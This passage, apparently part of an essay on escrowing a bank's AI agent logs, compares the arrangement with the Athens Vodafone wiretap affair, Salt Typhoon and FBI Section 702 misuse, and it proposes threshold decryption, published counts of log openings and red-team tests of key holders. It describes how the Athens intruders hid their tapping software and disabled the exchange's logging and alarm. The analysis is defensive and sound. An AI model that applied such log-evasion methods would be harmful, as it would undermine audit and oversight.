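A modern telephone exchange can copy a call to a line that the police use. For the exchanges that Vodafone Greece used, Ericsson offered one program that made the copies and a second, optional program in which staff recorded court orders. An auditor could then compare the taps with the orders. Prevelakis and Spinellis report in *The Athens Affair* that Vodafone received the first program in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the second. Its exchanges could therefore tap phones, but it had no list of orders to compare the taps with.

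In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three of these exchanges. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. The software, about 6,500 lines of code, kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and hid itself from lists of running programs. The intruders could type six spaces after certain harmless commands to turn off the exchange's transaction log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

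The intruders exposed the tapping in January 2005, when they updated their software and text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated and told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders. Based on these dates, the tapping lasted about seven months, although Abelson and colleagues say it lasted ten.

Much of the evidence was soon lost because the exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days and an upgrade in July wiped the access logs of two servers. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible or whether an insider had helped. The Greek privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

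Spinellis notes on his blog that Blaze took the affair as evidence that built-in wiretapping attracts abuse. Steven Bellovin, another of the eleven, agreed but also stressed the importance of logging and procedure. Bellovin's point is more useful to a bank that has already decided to let auditors in. The intruders could hide the taps because they controlled the machine that would have reported them, so a bank should use a different machine to count how often its log is opened.

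Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, broke into American telephone companies on a much larger scale. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. In December 2024, The Record reported that they probably still had access. Jacobs reports in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* that the hacking affected more than 200 American phone and internet providers.

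The Salt Typhoon case shows that hackers who were already inside US telecom networks found the wiretapping systems worth searching. The public evidence doesn't show that those systems let the hackers in, so the case supports a narrower claim than critics of police access often make when they cite it as proof that they were right. Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* reports that the hackers got in through flaws in equipment made by Fortinet and Cisco. In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), an FBI official described the interception systems as only one of several targets.

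A list of wiretaps can tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the police are watching. Abelson and colleagues cite a case in which Chinese hackers looked at Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for that reason. More recently, an unnamed source told CNN that a breach at the FBI had affected the systems it uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The FBI confirmed only that it had found suspicious activity on its networks, according to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*. The bank's log of readings would be a similar target.

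The official response to Salt Typhoon is discouraging too. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government was warned four years earlier about a "perilous" situation in the country's telephone networks. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law requiring carriers to make wiretaps possible also obliged them to secure their networks. It later revoked the ruling by two votes to one. Its chairman argued that the ruling had stretched a wiretapping law into a general cybersecurity law, and the majority preferred voluntary measures and narrower rules. Carriers still have to provide access, but their duty to protect it is less clear. A regulator that requires access to agents' logs should impose both duties in the same rule.

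### Misuse by people with permission

FBI staff misused data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act through access they already had. The law lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those exchanged with Americans, without a warrant for each person. FBI staff may search part of this data for an American's name only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

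The FBI had logged such searches for years without marking which ones concerned Americans. In October 2018, the court that supervises the programme ruled that this was inadequate. The FBI lost its appeal in July 2019 and then changed its systems to require staff to mark searches about Americans and give reasons for some of them.

Justice Department lawyers reviewed searches from these records and asked staff to justify them. They found that the FBI had searched for 133 people arrested around the May and June 2020 protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. In another case, an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to justify a search. Press reports put the total of improper searches at more than 278,000.

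The court described these searches in an April 2022 opinion. The government released a redacted version in May 2023, so the public learned about the searches for protesters almost three years after the protests.

By then the FBI had changed its rules. Before the summer of 2021, some of its systems automatically included Section 702 data in general searches. Afterwards, staff had to choose to include it, and a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches. Later rules required a written reason before anyone read the results of a search about an American, and senior approval for politically sensitive searches. In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly all searches about Americans and ordered the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days. A proposal to require a judge's warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote.

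| Year to the end of November | Searches about Americans that the FBI reported |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | about 119,000 |
| 2023 | about 57,000 |
| 2024 | about 5,500 |

A single hacking investigation accounted for much of the first figure, but the fall is still large. The FBI blamed many of the improper searches on staff who had misunderstood the rule or hadn't realised which data they were searching. If that is right, changing the default setting probably helped more than threatening punishment would have.

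The published counts also depend on what the system records as a search. In 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff had been using a filter to pick out particular people's messages, and that the system did not record this as a search. The figures in the table may therefore be too low. A bank could make the same mistake if it logged every search of its agents' records but not the sorting and filtering of results on screen.

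These events suggest that permission rules alone don't prevent misuse. They also show that a record of access can expose misuse and help reduce it, but very slowly if the record gives no reasons for the access and the findings stay secret. A bank's auditors should be able to act within weeks, because the bank is smaller than the FBI and its log isn't classified.

### How far the comparison carries

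The systems that Abelson and colleagues criticised differ in several ways from an escrowed log at a single bank.

| | Police access to encrypted messages | Auditors' access to one bank's agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Without escrow | Only the sender and the recipient can read the messages | Many of the bank's staff can read the log |
| Who may ask | Over 17,000 American agencies in 1997, and others abroad | A few auditors and regulators |
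| How fast | Within two hours | Within days, for most audits |
| Notice to the owner | None | Usually possible, unless the bank is a suspect |
| What the key opens | Live conversations and stored data | Stored entries, one at a time if each has its own key |

The most important difference is who could read the data before escrow was added. Adding escrow to a private messaging service creates access that nobody had before, but a bank that encrypts a readable log and gives outsiders shares of the key removes access from most of its staff.

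Both papers allow for a company keeping access to its own data or its employees' devices. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues treated a company's recovery of its own stored data as a separate problem, because the few people involved often know each other and have no reason to hide what they are doing, and the data's owner can watch for misuse. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' devices, but warned that it would be hard to extend such an arrangement to the whole world.

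Slower access also removes the main obstacle to splitting the key. An auditor investigating last month's e-mails can wait two days, so the holders can keep their shares offline. Security staff who must stop a misbehaving agent can't wait, but the bank could leave the last 24 hours of the log readable to them and put the rest in escrow. If the log grows by 10,000 entries a day and the bank keeps them for six months, a thief who broke into the security department would get 10,000 entries instead of 1.8 million.

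Auditors may need their access more than the police do. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none. This didn't happen, and the police gained other ways to watch suspects. Auditors have fewer alternatives, because methods such as following a suspect or questioning his friends don't work on an AI agent.

Still, several of the differences disappear once the agent deals with the public. If the bank's agent talks to customers about their debts and divorces, its log contains the same kind of private messages that Clipper's opponents wanted to protect. The bank's staff can at least read the policy, but the customers didn't choose the key holders and may never learn that anyone opened the log.

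A thief could also do more with an agent's log than with a recorded telephone call, because the log may contain working passwords. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found programs connecting agents to tools often have broad access to the computers they run on, so one password might open far more than the bank expects. In 2011, thieves stole the starting values of other organisations' login devices from the security company RSA, which put those organisations at risk too. Even if the bank keeps the passwords it knows about out of the log, a tool's reply may contain one that nobody recognised.

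Jurisdiction is a smaller problem for a bank than for a messaging service, because the bank already answers to known regulators. It would become serious if each regulator insisted on a separate key to the log. Suppose there are ten such keys, and each has a 2% chance of being stolen or leaked each year, independently of the others. The chance of losing control of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Giving each regulator a share of a key that is useless without other shares would add much less risk.

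The comparison is closest if a law requires every company to escrow its agents' logs with a few approved custodians. Nearly all the objections of 1997 would then apply, because the system would involve thousands of investigators, disputes between countries, and stores of keys valuable enough to interest a foreign intelligence service.

### What escrow's defenders can answer

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues wrote that their objections applied even to systems that split the key, because somebody would still have to put the parts together quickly and the assembled key would be a new target. Defenders of escrow can now answer much of this, since threshold decryption never assembles the key and ordinary audits aren't urgent. But splitting a key in half still at least doubles the number of organisations to pay and supervise.

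They would also publish how often anyone opens a log. Suppose judges report approving the opening of 310 entries in a year, all with the same two shares. The equipment of each of those two holders should then report that its share was used 310 times. If both report 312, someone has to explain the two extra uses. Vodafone's missing program would have allowed the same comparison of court orders with taps. The check is harder to defeat when several holders count separately, because an intruder would have to falsify all their counts in the same way.

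Publishing how many log entries each regulator opens can also discourage searches made without specific grounds. A regulator that opened 50,000 entries in a year, when comparable regulators opened 300, would have to defend the number to a legislature or the press.

This reply is good, but several objections survive it.

A thief who copies enough shares can decrypt entries on his own computer, and the holders' equipment will not count those decryptions. Matthew Green, who joined the group in 2015, was also among the researchers who concluded that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

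The number of times a log was opened also shows little about whether each opening was proper. The FBI's figure of 3 million searches didn't show which ones broke the rules, and the lawyers had to examine particular searches and ask for reasons to find out. A regulator's employee could give a plausible reason and still be reading the log to help a friend, so somebody has to review the reasons as well as the number of openings.

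People tend to find new uses for access that was granted for one purpose. The US government collected Section 702 data from foreigners abroad, but FBI staff searched it for Americans arrested at protests. A bank might create its log to investigate insider dealing and later receive requests to open it for cases about tax, immigration or an employee's divorce. Even if the cryptography requires three people to approve each opening, a legislature can still add to the grounds for approval.

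The holders may change over time. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that a company holding keys might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a customer's competitor. Replacing such a holder would not protect entries already copied if former holders kept enough old key shares to decrypt them.

Escrow may also lead a bank to keep more log entries than it otherwise would. In the earlier example, one holder had a 5% chance of losing the key, and dividing it among three holders reduced this to 0.7%. Suppose a bank's readable log has the same 5% chance of theft and covers 30 days, or 300,000 entries, so the expected loss is 15,000 entries. If the bank adopts escrow and therefore keeps a full year, or 3.65 million entries, the expected loss at 0.7% is about 25,600. The bank's clients are then worse off, even though the encryption works as promised. The bank should therefore set its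 retention period before it chooses its encryption, and not extend it afterwards merely because the log seems safer.

Escrow looks like an improvement for an organisation that would otherwise keep a readable log, if its auditors rarely open the log and can wait for access. The case against escrow is much stronger if the organisation would otherwise keep no record of customers' conversations, or if governments want a single system for everyone's agents.

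### Evidence that would settle it

Independent specialists could test the custodians and key holders by trying to get past their safeguards. They should use forged court orders and offers of bribes as well as hacking, because an attacker may find it easier to deceive a clerk than to break the encryption. Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that a thief with an officer's signing key could produce requests that look genuine. The testers could plant marked entries in the encrypted log and count an attack as successful only if they read one. Even 20 failed attacks would show, with 95% confidence, only that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 14% of the time. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and money than the testers, so a successful attack by the testers would be stronger evidence than a failed one.

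The holders should publish how many requests they received and refused, how many entries they opened, and how long each request stayed secret. An outside reviewer would then check a random sample of openings to see whether the stated reasons were true. If the reviewer examined 500 and found ten improper, the misuse rate would probably be between 1% and 4%. We would need the same figure for ordinary logs to judge whether that is good, and few companies seem to know how often their administrators read entries out of curiosity. A bank could begin measuring this before it adopts escrow.

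The most direct evidence would come from comparing how often escrowed and ordinary logs are breached. Suppose 3% of ordinary company log stores suffer a theft each year. If 33 escrowed logs of similar size and value had no thefts in three years, that would be reasonably good evidence that escrow is safer, because at a 3% annual rate the chance of no thefts is only about 5%. A shorter or smaller trial would provide very little evidence.

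Such a comparison would be unfair if thefts from escrowed logs were harder to detect. The intruders in Athens went unnoticed for more than five months, and a thief with copied shares might never cause a fault that exposes him. Researchers could plant the same worthless passwords in both kinds of log and watch for attempts to use them. They should also count the readable entries each thief obtained, since thieves could break into escrowed logs as often as ordinary ones and still get far fewer readable entries.
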